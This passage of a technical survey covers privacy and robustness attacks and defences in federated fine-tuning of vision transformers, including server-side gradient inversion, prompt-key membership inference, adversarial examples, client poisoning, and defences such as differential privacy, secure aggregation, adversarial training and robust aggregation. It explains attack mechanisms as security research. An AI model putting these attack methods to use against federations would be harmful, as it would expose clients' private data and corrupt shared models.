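MineGrad isn't designed to preserve accuracy either, but it needs only one round. Sami and colleagues suggest attacking in an early round, when accuracy is low anyway. The server may already have the images by the time a client notices that something is wrong, so detection helps only if it happens before the first upload.

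A checksum would reveal an altered backbone in time, unless the server also supplied the original backbone, as Sami and colleagues assume. Clients can also agree in advance on the starting values of the adapters or LoRA matrices.

### Membership inference through prompts

Some federations tune a pool of prompts instead of a single one. Each prompt has a learned vector called a key. For every training image, the client computes a feature vector with the frozen backbone, picks the few prompts whose keys are closest in direction to that vector, and trains only those prompts.

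*Leveraging Soft Prompts for Privacy Attacks in Federated Prompt Tuning* (Nguyen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious server can use this selection to test whether a client has a particular image. In the attack, called PromptMIA, the server first computes the image's feature vector. Before a round, it replaces some keys with ones that are closer to this vector than any ordinary key is. If the client trains on the image, it must select exactly the prompts with those keys, and the server sees afterwards that all of them have changed.

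The experiments had 80 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Each image selected four prompts from a pool of 20, and the server replaced four keys. On three transformers, including ViT-B/32, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time even with large batches, compared with 50% for guessing. A cruder version with four identical keys did much worse on large batches.

By design, the attack never misses an image that the client trained on, so its only errors are false alarms, which occur when other images happen to select all the altered prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also report an advantage (the hit rate minus the false alarm rate) above 90%, so the false alarm rate was below 10%. That is low if half of the tested images belong to the client, as in the experiment. But if a server tests 1,000 images and only ten belong to the client, a 10% rate would produce 99 false alarms and ten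 correct detections.

Clients would struggle to spot the altered keys. Of the standard outlier detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried, two caught almost none of them, and Isolation Forest flagged them all but also flagged almost all the ordinary keys.

### Differential privacy

Large batches and frozen embeddings make known attacks harder, but they give no guarantee against new ones. Differential privacy does. It limits what anyone can learn about one training example, whatever method they use. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set U of possible outputs,

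$$\Pr[M(D) \in U] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in U] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

To apply this to membership inference, let U be the set of all uploads that would lead the server to conclude that an image was in the data. The left side is then the hit rate, and the probability on the right is the false alarm rate. With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false alarm rate of 1%, the server can detect at most 2.7% of the images that are in the data. If an image is equally likely to be in or out, the server can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. This limit is 73% for ε = 1, 95% for ε = 3 and more than 99.9% for ε = 8, so the larger values allow a great deal of leakage.

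To achieve differential privacy, a client clips the gradient of each image to a maximum length C, adds the clipped gradients together, and adds random noise in proportion to C:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\sum_{j \in S} \text{clip}(g_j) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

S is the batch, and σ sets the amount of noise. No image can then change the sum by more than C, and the noise hides a change of that size. This is true for any model parameters, so the guarantee holds even if the server has tampered with them. But the guarantee is for single images, so a patient with ten scans in the data has much weaker protection.

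Clipping and noise are both needed. In tests by Badiya and colleagues on CIFAR-10, clipping alone reduced SSIM only from 0.79 (without a defence) to 0.77, because their attack compares only the directions of gradients, which clipping preserves. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced SSIM to 0.31, and noise of 0.1 reduced it to 0.03.

The opposite was true for MineGrad on a language model, where clipping stopped the attack but noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 did not. Text is easier to recover from noisy updates than images are, because the server only has to find the nearest word to each noisy token, while a noisy image patch stays noisy. Sami and colleagues do not report how well the defences work when MineGrad targets images.

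### What the noise costs

Differential privacy adds noise to the gradient of every trained parameter, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters. That length is about 9,260σC for full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 and about 285σC for rank-2 LoRA, while the clipped gradient of an image has a length of at most C in both cases. Differential privacy therefore disrupts training less when fewer parameters are trained.

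LoRA gives back part of this advantage because the model multiplies its two matrices. With noise N_A and N_B, the product becomes

$$(A + N_A)(B + N_B) = AB + A N_B + N_A B + N_A N_B$$

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the total disturbance for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. It was smaller for LoRA than for full fine-tuning when there was little noise, but larger when there was more. Freezing A, as some averaging schemes do, removes the last term. The paper's method, LA-LoRA, trains A and B in alternate local steps, so only one of them receives new noise at a time. On Tiny-ImageNet with ε = 1, a Swin Transformer trained this way was 16.83 percentage points more accurate than one trained with the best earlier method. The accuracy lost at a given ε therefore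 depends heavily on the training method.

Nguyen and colleagues provide the clearest figures for how much adding noise reduces accuracy. They added noise to the clients' images instead of their gradients and measured the accuracy of ViT-B/32. The mixed set combines four image collections.

| Data | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78% | 62% | 59% | 50% |
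| Tiny-ImageNet | 86% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Mixed set | 76% | 64% | 59% | 55% |

At ε = 3, PromptMIA still had a success rate of about 95% when batches contained one or four images, but 95% is also the highest rate that differential privacy allows at this ε. The noise did reduce the attack's success on larger batches, but it lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 28 percentage points. Adding noise to images is probably inefficient, because each image needs enough noise to hide it, while noise added to a summed gradient protects the whole batch.

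Nguyen and colleagues did not test adding noise to gradients. They argue that it would be useless because PromptMIA detects which prompts changed, regardless of how much. This is true if clients add noise only to the prompts they selected. If clients added noise to all 20 prompts, the unselected ones would change too, and the privacy guarantee would also cover which prompts were selected.

Badiya and colleagues measured accuracy and leakage from gradient inversion over complete federated training with very uneven data (α = 0.1). Adding more noise reduced both. Reconstruction also became harder as training progressed, even without noise.

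### What secure aggregation adds

Badiya and colleagues also tested their attack under secure aggregation, using the sum of four clients' updates. With one image per client, SSIM was 0.59, close to the 0.63 for a single client with four images. With four images per client, PSNR was 13.5 and SSIM 0.25, almost the same as for one client with 16 images. So if the server follows the protocol, secure aggregation seems to work like a larger batch. It gives little protection to a few clients with one image each, but with thousands of images in the sum, this kind of attack would probably recover nothing useful. The server also can't link a recovered image to a particular client.

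A malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending different parameters to different clients. Sami and colleagues tested this with MineGrad on a language model. Non-target clients received parameters that made the relevant gradients zero, so the sum contained only the targets' data. The server recovered short texts completely from the sum, with either 25 or 100 clients participating. Secure aggregation does not check that all clients have the same model, but they could check this by comparing checksums with one another.

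Nguyen and colleagues also list secure aggregation as a defence that does not stop PromptMIA. The server can still tell from the summed updates whether a prompt changed. The sum alone would reveal only that some client has the image, though, and more clients would mean more false alarms.

Secure aggregation is more useful when combined with differential privacy. Because the server sees only the sum of the updates, each client can add less noise than it would need alone: half as much with four hospitals, and a tenth as much with 100 clients. The combination also weakens the attack in which the server sends clients different parameters, since the other clients' noise remains in the sum even when their gradients are zero. Sharing the noise does not protect a client if the other clients are fakes run by the server, because the fakes can leave out their noise.

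## Altered images at test time

Adversarial examples, unlike backdoors, require no tampering with training, so screening clients' uploads or resetting LoRA matrices does not stop them. For an image x with label y and a finished model f with parameters θ, the attacker looks for the small change δ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)$$

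Here ℓ is the loss, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. A common limit ε is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range.

Such small changes can work because an image has so many values. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to colour value i. For small changes, the loss rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, which is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction of its gradient:

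$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an average |gᵢ| of only 0.001 allows an attack to raise the loss by about 4.7. A model that gave the correct class a probability of 95% would then give it less than 1%. (The gradient size is invented, and the approximation is rough for changes this large.) The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) carries out this attack in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and trims any change that exceeds the limit.

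### Why taking part helps the attacker

A client can use its copy of the shared model to compute the exact gradient that the formula requires. Under plain FedAvg, all clients have the same model, so an image that fools one client's copy also fools the others.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. Queyrut and colleagues measured it for a ViT-B/16 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the model had classified correctly, with ε at about 8/255. FGSM lowered accuracy from 100% to 38.6%, and PGD lowered it to zero.

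An outsider can come close to this position when the backbone is public, because with rank-2 LoRA the outsider lacks only about a thousandth of the parameters. The square trigger that Zhai and colleagues designed for ShadowFPT fooled an honestly tuned CLIP model on about half of the images. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) adds adversarial examples to the LoRA training of CLIP because ordinary fine-tuning on clean images does not in itself make a model robust.

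*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who is a current or former client in a federation where each participant keeps a slightly different local model. The attacker creates adversarial examples on its own model and relies on them to transfer, that is, to fool the other models too. One client is enough for this attack in a federation of any size, whereas a poisoner's influence depends on its share of the updates.

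A theorem gives, under simplifying assumptions, an upper limit on how much the loss on an altered image can differ between the attacker's model and the victim's. The limit is lower when the two clients have similar mixes of classes, so attacks should transfer well between hospitals with similar patients. But the theorem does not show that attacks fail between dissimilar clients, because the actual difference can be far below the limit.

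### Clients that wait until training is over

Some systems try to keep the shared model secret from the clients, for example by encrypting it inside a phone app. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, studied how malicious clients could still attack such a model. The clients follow the protocol throughout training, so the server cannot detect them then. Afterwards they pool their data, train a substitute model and use it to create adversarial examples.

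The experiments used convolutional networks and divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients. The transfer rate is the share of altered images that fooled the federated model among those that fooled the substitute. It counts only images that both models classified correctly before alteration.

A ResNet50 substitute trained on data from 20 clients reached a transfer rate of 90%. With data from one or two clients, the rate was about 3%, but it rose to 36% and 48% when the attackers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and varied their training images. With AutoAttack, a stronger attack, data from three clients was enough for a rate above 80%.

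The effect of pretraining is worrying for federated fine-tuning because the attacker can start from the same backbone as the federation. The substitute might then resemble the target much more closely than in these experiments. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a fine-tuned vision transformer.

Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred less when the data were more uneven or the server averaged more clients per round. They conclude that federated models are more robust than centrally trained ones of equal accuracy. The difference depends partly on when training stops. With adversarial training (explained below) on CIFAR-10, a federated ResNet50 had a robust accuracy of 36.4% and a centralized one 23.3% when both stopped at a clean accuracy of about 80%. After full training, the centralized model was more robust, at 46.1% against 39.1%. On a 200-class version of ImageNet,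 the federated model was more robust in both comparisons.

### Hiding the first layers

The protected-hardware defence by Queyrut and colleagues, called Pelta, hides the model's first layers from the client that runs it. If z stands for the tokens that enter the first transformer block, the chain rule splits the attacker's gradient into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}$$

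The client can still compute the second factor, which determines how the tokens should change. Pelta hides the first, which converts this into changes to pixels. In a vision transformer, Pelta hides the patch embedding, the class token and the positional embeddings. For ViT-B/16, these take up about 12 MB, which is small enough to fit in the protected area of a phone's processor.

Queyrut and colleagues tested ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 against five attacks. Robust accuracy was between 0% and 38.6% without Pelta and between 88.9% and 97.3% with it. Under Pelta, the attackers had to replace the missing factor with a random one, so their changes were not much better than noise.

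*Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) also protected a pair of models, a larger vision transformer and a convolutional network, one of which was chosen at random to classify each image. Without this protection, an attack designed to fool both models left the pair with a robust accuracy of 27.2%. Protecting both models raised this to 98.8%. Hiding only the transformer's first layers raised it to 49.7%, because the attack then concentrated on the convolutional network and fooled it almost every time.

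These figures come from a simulation that withheld the hidden values from the attacker. The researchers did not run the models on protected hardware or measure how much it would slow the models down. Pelta offers no protection against attackers who don't need the gradients, such as those who train a substitute model.

Pelta is weakest when the backbone is public. In a vision transformer, the hidden factor is the patch-embedding matrix E. LoRA leaves E, the class token and the positional embeddings unchanged, so an attacker can take them from the public file and compute the full gradient. Queyrut and colleagues mention that attackers might exploit commonly used embeddings and suggest that the defender could train its own, but they leave this for future work. As tested, Pelta would therefore give practically no protection to a federation that fine-tunes a public model with LoRA. Under full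 fine-tuning the embeddings change, but the public version may still be a good approximation.

### Adversarial training across clients

The main alternative is to make the model itself robust. In adversarial training, the model trains on altered images with their correct labels. The federated version combines two optimization problems:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_k}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)\right]$$

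D_k is client k's data set and n_k is its size. Each client solves the inner problem by attacking its own copy of the model, then trains on the altered images and uploads its update. The server averages the updates as usual.

Uneven data cause more trouble in adversarial training than in ordinary training. As a client's copy of the model drifts towards the classes in that client's data, the client's attacks increasingly target that copy's errors, and training on these attacks can push the copy further from the others. Clients also attack the averaged model, which people will eventually use, only at the start of a round.

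Aldahdooh and colleagues appear to have been the first to test this with vision transformers. Five clients fully fine-tuned pretrained models on CIFAR-10 for 50 rounds, all taking part in every round. They altered half the images in each batch with a seven-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. The data were either split evenly or restricted to four or two classes per client.

The study compared three ways of turning an image into tokens. ViT-S and ViT-B cut the image into ordinary patches, T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens, and TNT also processes the details within each patch. The table gives clean and robust accuracy under FedAvg for models whose head uses the class token.

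| Model | Ordinary training, even data: clean | Even data: clean / robust | Four classes: clean / robust | Two classes: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 97.4% | 82.7% / 35.6% | 75.2% / 29.6% | 58.5% / 10.8% |
| ViT-B | 98.7% | 96.9% / 28.0% | 95.6% / 14.4% | 87.8% / 5.0% |
| T2T-ViT | 98.1% | 97.8% / 11.1% | 96.4% / 16.9% | 85.6% / 1.9% |
| TNT-S | 97.9% | 83.5% / 36.9% | 74.8% / 31.9% | 57.7% / 11.9% |

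Even the most robust model in the table misclassified over 60% of attacked images, and its clean accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. ViT-B lost less than two points of clean accuracy but was less robust than the smaller ViT-S. With two classes per client, no model was much better than random guessing on attacked images.

The true robustness is probably lower than reported. The researchers reported the round with the best robust accuracy for each model, and they tested with the same kind of attack they used in training. They did not try stronger attacks such as AutoAttack. The results also seem noisy, because T2T-ViT became more robust when the clients had four classes each, and there is no obvious reason why uneven data should help.

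Heads that read only the patch tokens had mixed results. Aldahdooh and colleagues advise against them. With ViT-B on even data, such a head reduced robust accuracy from 28.0% to 22.8%, but with ViT-S on uneven data under FedAvg, it was 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more robust than the class-token head.

The choice of averaging rule mattered mainly for uneven data. For ViT-S with four classes per client, existing methods designed to reduce client drift (FedProx, FedGate and SCAFFOLD) had robust accuracies of 20% to 22%, compared with 29.6% for FedAvg. On even data, FedGate and SCAFFOLD were about as good as FedAvg.

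Aldahdooh and colleagues propose an aggregation rule, FedWAvg, which gives more weight to clients whose classification head stays close in direction to the shared one. With two classes per client, it raised ViT-B's robust accuracy from 5.0% under FedAvg to 13.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 87.8% to 83.6%. The robust accuracy is still too low for the model to be usable against an attacker.

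### Transformers and convolutional networks

There is no good evidence that vision transformers are inherently more robust than convolutional networks. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite a comparison of centrally trained models by Bai and colleagues, who matched a small transformer (DeiT-S) and a ResNet-50 in size and training. After adversarial training, the two were about equally robust to PGD and AutoAttack.

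In tests by Queyrut and colleagues, PGD reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and all three convolutional networks to zero on CIFAR-10 when the models had no adversarial training. The weaker FGSM attack left ViT-B/16 with 38.6% accuracy, two ResNets with 24% and 30%, and BiT with 84.8%, so the robustness ranking depends on the particular network as much as on whether it is a transformer or a convolutional network.

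Transformers could still have an advantage in federated learning, because they tend to learn faster than convolutional networks from uneven data. Whether this makes them more robust after federated adversarial training is unknown. Aldahdooh and colleagues did not train a convolutional network for comparison.

### The cost for weak devices

Adversarial training requires much more computation from clients. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. With seven steps on half of the images, one batch takes about 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 times as much computation as in ordinary training. ViT-B/16 also needs about 990 MB of memory for its parameters, gradients and optimizer state, plus memory for each image's intermediate results. A hospital could probably meet these requirements, but most phones could not.

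One proposed solution is to let powerful clients do the adversarial training and pass on the robustness to others. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a method by Hong and colleagues that does this by sharing batch-normalization statistics, which are running averages of a network's internal values. The method conflicts with secure aggregation because the server needs each client's parameters. It also does not carry over directly to standard vision transformers, whose normalization does not use such averages.

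Training fewer parameters reduces the upload and the memory needed, but the attack steps still require computing the gradient through the whole network, back to the image. Training fewer parameters need not reduce robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compared methods in centralized training on CIFAR-10. Training a scattered 3.6% of ViT-B's weights gave higher robust accuracy than training all of them, under all four attacks tested. It also beat LoRA by 2.8 percentage points under PGD and 3.0 points in clean accuracy, with 3.1 million trained parameters against LoRA's 4.7 million. On two other transformers, full training was about one point more robust.

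The suggested explanation is that full training overfits to the attacks it includes. If so, a federation of small hospitals, each with few images, might benefit even more, but there are no federated results.

### Tuning prompts adversarially

*FedAPT* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to prompts for a frozen CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. It focuses on a problem that arises when each client has only a few of the classes. A client with ten of 100 classes can create attacks that make the model confuse those ten, but not attacks that make it choose one of the other 90, and the finished model has to withstand both kinds.

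FedAPT gives clients information about the missing classes without sharing images. The server combines text embeddings from all clients into a summary called the beacon. A small network generates visual prompts for the image encoder from the beacon and the learned text prompts. Clients train this network and the text prompts on altered images, and the server averages each across clients.

In the main experiment, each client held ten ImageNet classes that no other client had, with eight images per class. All clients took part in all 30 rounds of training. Without tuning the model further, the researchers then attacked it on ImageNet and 14 other data sets. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 1/255. The best baseline is adversarial tuning of visual prompts with FedAvg, except on EuroSAT, where it is adversarial tuning of text prompts.

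| Images attacked with PGD | Best baseline | FedAPT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.6% | 28.4% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 62.0% | 71.4% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Average of all 15 data sets | 21.2% | 27.8% |

FedAPT was more robust on average than all five baselines, but the model still misclassified most attacked images. On satellite images, it did worse than random guessing among the ten classes. The limit on changes to the images was only an eighth of that in the experiments by Aldahdooh and colleagues. Under another attack, designed by Carlini and Wagner, FedAPT's average accuracy fell to 16.9%, still ten points above the best baseline.

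FedAPT's advantage depends on uneven data, as its design would suggest. It beat the best baseline by 8.8 percentage points with ten ImageNet classes per client, but by only 0.7 with 100. When every client had all 1,000 classes, it was no better than the simpler methods. Removing the beacon lowered robust accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the model moved from ImageNet to other data sets, so the beacon explains only part of the gain.

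Zhai and colleagues report that FedAPT also had the highest clean accuracy. However, they compared it with other adversarially tuned prompts, so the result does not show how much accuracy a federation would lose by choosing adversarial over ordinary prompt tuning.

### Whether malicious clients can undo the gain

A malicious client can poison the robustness a model learns in training, just as it can poison anything else the model learns from clients. It could train only on clean images and upload the result. This update would look much like one from an honest client whose device is too weak for adversarial training. Since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, the sabotage might even raise it. To detect the sabotage, honest clients would have to attack each new version of the model and measure its robust accuracy.

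Filtering uploads may also do harm. Aldahdooh and colleagues cite Lee's finding that, in convolutional networks, aggregation rules meant to resist malicious clients substantially reduced adversarial robustness. FedWAvg's designers acknowledge that it does not protect against malicious clients. It could even favour them, because a client that alters only the backbone and returns the classification head unchanged gets the highest possible similarity score.

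There seem to be no published measurements of how many malicious clients it would take to remove a federated vision transformer's robustness. If five hospitals are weighted equally, one that skips adversarial training contributes a fifth of each average. That would probably weaken the robustness without eliminating it, but a client that scales up its update or deliberately trains the model to misread altered images could weaken it further.

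### Ordinary changes in images

A new scanner, a noisier camera or a different group of patients can also lower accuracy without any attacker. Robustness to adversarial examples does not guarantee robustness to such shifts, and there is little recent evidence on how much they affect transformers fine-tuned by federated learning.

The closest paper is *FedRAPP* (2026), which studies clients that adjust CLIP's prompts to the unlabelled images they have to classify. Sharing these prompts often did not help. With one of the two tuning methods tested, six of seven existing federated methods were less accurate on variants of ImageNet than clients working alone. FedRAPP, which accounts for how reliable each client's prompts are, reached 61.0% accuracy, compared with 60.1% without federation. With the same tuning method on nine other data sets with uneven data, all the existing methods did worse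 than no federation, while FedRAPP did 1.2 points better than no federation.

The choice of fine-tuning method may matter more than these small differences. In the satellite-image study by Lösche and colleagues, full fine-tuning almost destroyed CLIP's ability to classify ImageNet photographs, while LoRA preserved it. This suggests that LoRA keeps more of the general features that could help with unfamiliar images. But the study did not test satellite images taken by a new sensor, and classifying those is a different task from classifying ImageNet photographs.

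## Defences: filtering, limiting and repairing updates

To defend against poisoning, a server can leave out updates that look wrong, limit how far one update can move the model, or repair the shared model after averaging. Most filters have to read each client's update, so they do not work with ordinary secure aggregation. The best-known rules date from 2017 to 2022 and come from research on much smaller networks, but researchers still use them as baselines for newer defences.

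### Median and trimmed mean

Suppose five clients send the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 9.0 for one parameter. Their mean is 2.6, more than twice the value any honest client sent. The coordinate-wise median (2018) sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, here 1.0. The trimmed mean, from the same year, drops the c largest and c smallest values and averages the rest. With c = 1, it gives (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3, or about 1.03.

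Suppose the attacker sends 1.3 instead of 9.0. This is only 0.2 above the highest honest value, so a filter that rejects gross outliers would keep it. The mean becomes 1.06. If this happens in every round, the bias of 0.06 adds up to 3.0 over 50 rounds. The trimmed mean discards the 1.3 but also the honest 0.9, so the result is still too high at 1.03. The median stays at 1.0, but only because two honest clients sent exactly the same value.

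An attacker can also shift the median, especially when honest clients' updates differ widely. If four honest clients send 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8, their average and median are both 1.0. An attacker who also sends 1.8 raises the median to 1.4 while staying within the honest range.

In A Little Is Enough, an attack from 2019, the attacker estimates the average and spread of the honest updates and shifts each parameter by a small multiple of the spread. In the benchmark *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues tested it against 17 defences on uneven data, with one local training step per round. Average accuracy across the defences fell from 93.7% to 31.6% on handwritten digits, but only from 63.0% to 57.7% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the smaller drop on CIFAR-10 to an automatic setting that made the shift too small.

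### Krum

Krum (2017) compares whole updates instead of single parameters. With n clients, of which at most f are malicious, it gives each update a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Here Nᵢ contains the n − f − 2 updates closest to update i. The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

In the example with 9.0, n is 5 and f is 1, so each update has two neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 9.0 scores 62.41 + 64 = 126.41. Krum would choose 1.0.

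Using a single client's update wastes what the others learned, so a variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Both rules assume that n is greater than 2f + 2, so they need at least five clients to tolerate one attacker.

### FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLAME

FoolsGold (2018) gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar. An attacker who controls many clients tends to give them all the same aim, so their updates are more alike than those of honest clients with different data. To measure similarity, the server adds up each client's updates over many rounds and compares the angles between these totals in the model's output layer. This does not defend against an attacker who controls only one client, and it can penalize honest clients that hold similar data.

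FLTrust (2020) gives the server a small clean data set. In each round the server computes its own update, Δ₀, and gives client i the trust score

$$S_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

It then rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, weighted by trust. An update that points away from the server's gets no weight, however large it is. For example, if the server's update is (1, 0), an upload of (−5, 0) gets zero weight. An upload of (3, 4) is rescaled to (0.6, 0.8) and has a trust score of 0.6, so an attacker whose update points only partly in the server's direction still has some influence. An honest clinic whose patients are missing from the server's data could get little or no weight.

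In FLAME (2022), the server groups updates by direction and keeps the largest group, which it assumes is honest. It then clips these updates to their median length, averages them, and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

### Why honest clients look suspicious

All these rules treat unusual updates as a sign of dishonesty, but an honest client can send unusual updates because its data is different. For example, a children's hospital in a federation of hospitals for adults would send updates that differ from the others' in every round.

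*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this misleads filters that group updates. Some always split the updates into two groups and discard the smaller one, so they discard honest clients in any round without an attack. Others look for any number of dense groups, but honest updates may be scattered while coordinated malicious ones sit close together. *EnCAgg* proposes that the server should know at least two honest clients and use the distance between their updates to judge the rest. The server might know such clients in a hospital federation, but probably not in a phone network.

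In BackFed, Dao and colleagues measured how much these mistakes reduce accuracy. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy without any attack was 74.8% with plain averaging, 73.3% with norm clipping, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum, 54.1% with the median and 10.2% with FoolsGold.

In rounds without malicious clients, FLAME excluded 39.3% of updates, and another detector, BackdoorIndicator, excluded 99.1%. The model's accuracy with FLAME was still 72.6%, but an average over all test images would hide the damage if FLAME kept excluding the same few clients, such as the only hospital with examples of a rare disease. Dao and colleagues do not report which clients FLAME excluded.

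*SoK* compares even and uneven data under attack. The table gives results for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with several local passes per round. Accuracy is averaged over eight untargeted attacks, and attack success over seven data-poisoning attacks, six of which plant backdoors.

| Rule | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data | Attack success, even data | Attack success, uneven data |
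|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 75.1% | 56.5% | 90.9% | 75.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.1% | 48.8% | 82.7% | 60.7% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 59.4% | 49.7% |
| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| FoolsGold | 73.4% | 41.5% | 76.0% | 35.5% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 21.0% | 13.8% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 6.3% | 40.3% |

With uneven data, models defended by the trimmed mean, Krum or FoolsGold were less accurate under untargeted attack than undefended models. FLAME stopped nearly all backdoors with even data but let through 40% with uneven data. FoolsGold let through 35.5%, but this overstates its effectiveness because clean accuracy in those runs was only 24.8%.

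FLTrust did well throughout, but the server's clean data came from the same distribution as the clients' data. Dao and colleagues excluded such data from their threat model because they consider it contrary to the purpose of federated learning. This objection is weaker in federated fine-tuning, since the server may have suitable images from an earlier stage of training.

### What parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes

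Training fewer parameters should make distance-based filters stricter. Suppose honest updates differ from their average by independent noise of size s in each of d parameters. Two honest updates are then about 2ds² apart in squared distance. An attacker who uploads the honest average plus a shift of length h is only ds² + h² from each honest update. Krum therefore prefers the malicious update as long as

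$$h < s\sqrt{d}$$

For ViT-B/16, this limit is about 9,260s with full fine-tuning and about 285s with rank-2 LoRA. If s were the same in both cases, LoRA would leave the attacker 32 times less room. But s probably differs, because each LoRA parameter has to contribute more of the change to the model and may vary more between clients. Uneven data also help the attacker, because they increase s and so raise the limit.

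Filtering also needs much less memory with LoRA. To compare 100 updates, the server has to hold about 34 gigabytes for full updates but about 33 megabytes for rank-2 LoRA. FLAME also benefits because it adds noise to every trained parameter, so training fewer parameters reduces the total disturbance, as it does in differential privacy.

Rules that work parameter by parameter can distort LoRA updates, because the change to the model is the product of two matrices. Suppose each matrix is a single number and three clients send (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Their products are 3, 2 and 6, so the median change is 3. If the server takes the median of each matrix separately, it gets 2 and 2, whose product is 4. Krum avoids this error when it scores both matrices together, since it keeps one client's pair intact. However, it can still give honest clients poor scores when they express the same change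 with different matrices.

### Horus

*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Horus, a filter designed for LoRA. Clients share LoRA matrices for only two layers, the first feature layer and the classifier, and keep the rest of their networks local. The server scores each client by matrix A, which receives the layer's input, and ignores matrix B.

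Zhang, Li and colleagues based the choice of A on a comparison of the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. In A, the five largest of eight values made up more than 90% of the total, and this share was steady across rounds. In the example they show, the share was also lower for poisoned clients than for an honest one. B fluctuated so much that honest and poisoned clients often looked alike.

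Horus calculates two quantities from the singular values σ₁, …, σᵣ of a client's A. One is the share of the k largest values, and the other is the entropy, which is high when the values are similar in size:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_r}, \qquad R_k = p_1 + \dots + p_k, \qquad H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

A client's score is a weighted sum of how far each quantity lies from the round's average. The server excludes clients whose scores are above a chosen percentile (the paper suggests the 95th). It averages the rest, giving more weight to clients whose strongest direction aligns with that of the previous shared model.

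The experiments ran for 200 rounds with ten clients, two of which were malicious from round 20. Some clients used a convolutional network and others a recurrent network, a vision-LSTM. The experiments covered 54 settings, which combined six kinds of poisoning, three data sets and three degrees of unevenness. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that Horus was the most accurate of nine defences in 49 of these settings. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5.

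| Attack | Krum | Median | Best older defence | Horus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 39.5% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 57.4% |
| A Little Is Enough | 36.5% | 40.9% | 48.4% | 50.3% |
| Min-Max (stays within the honest spread) | 32.9% | 45.3% | 46.3% | 51.2% |

In a separate test with an attack that pushes parameters against the direction of honest training, scoring by A gave 48.4% accuracy, scoring by B gave 37.6%, and using both gave 39.8%. This supports the choice of A, but the size of the gap is puzzling because, with ten clients, the 95th percentile cutoff excludes at most one per round. At least one of the two malicious clients would therefore get through every time, whichever matrix the server used.

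There is no result for plain averaging under attack, or for Horus without its filter, so it is unclear how much the filter contributes. Sharing only two layers might account for much of the benefit. In the ablation test, limiting a version without LoRA to those layers raised accuracy by 12.9 percentage points. The older defences also had to combine convolutional and recurrent networks padded to the same shape, which they were not designed to do.

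The score does not change if a client reverses the sign of every entry in A, because the singular values stay the same and the measure of agreement in direction ignores sign. But the product AB then moves the model in the opposite direction. The published tests do not include this case.

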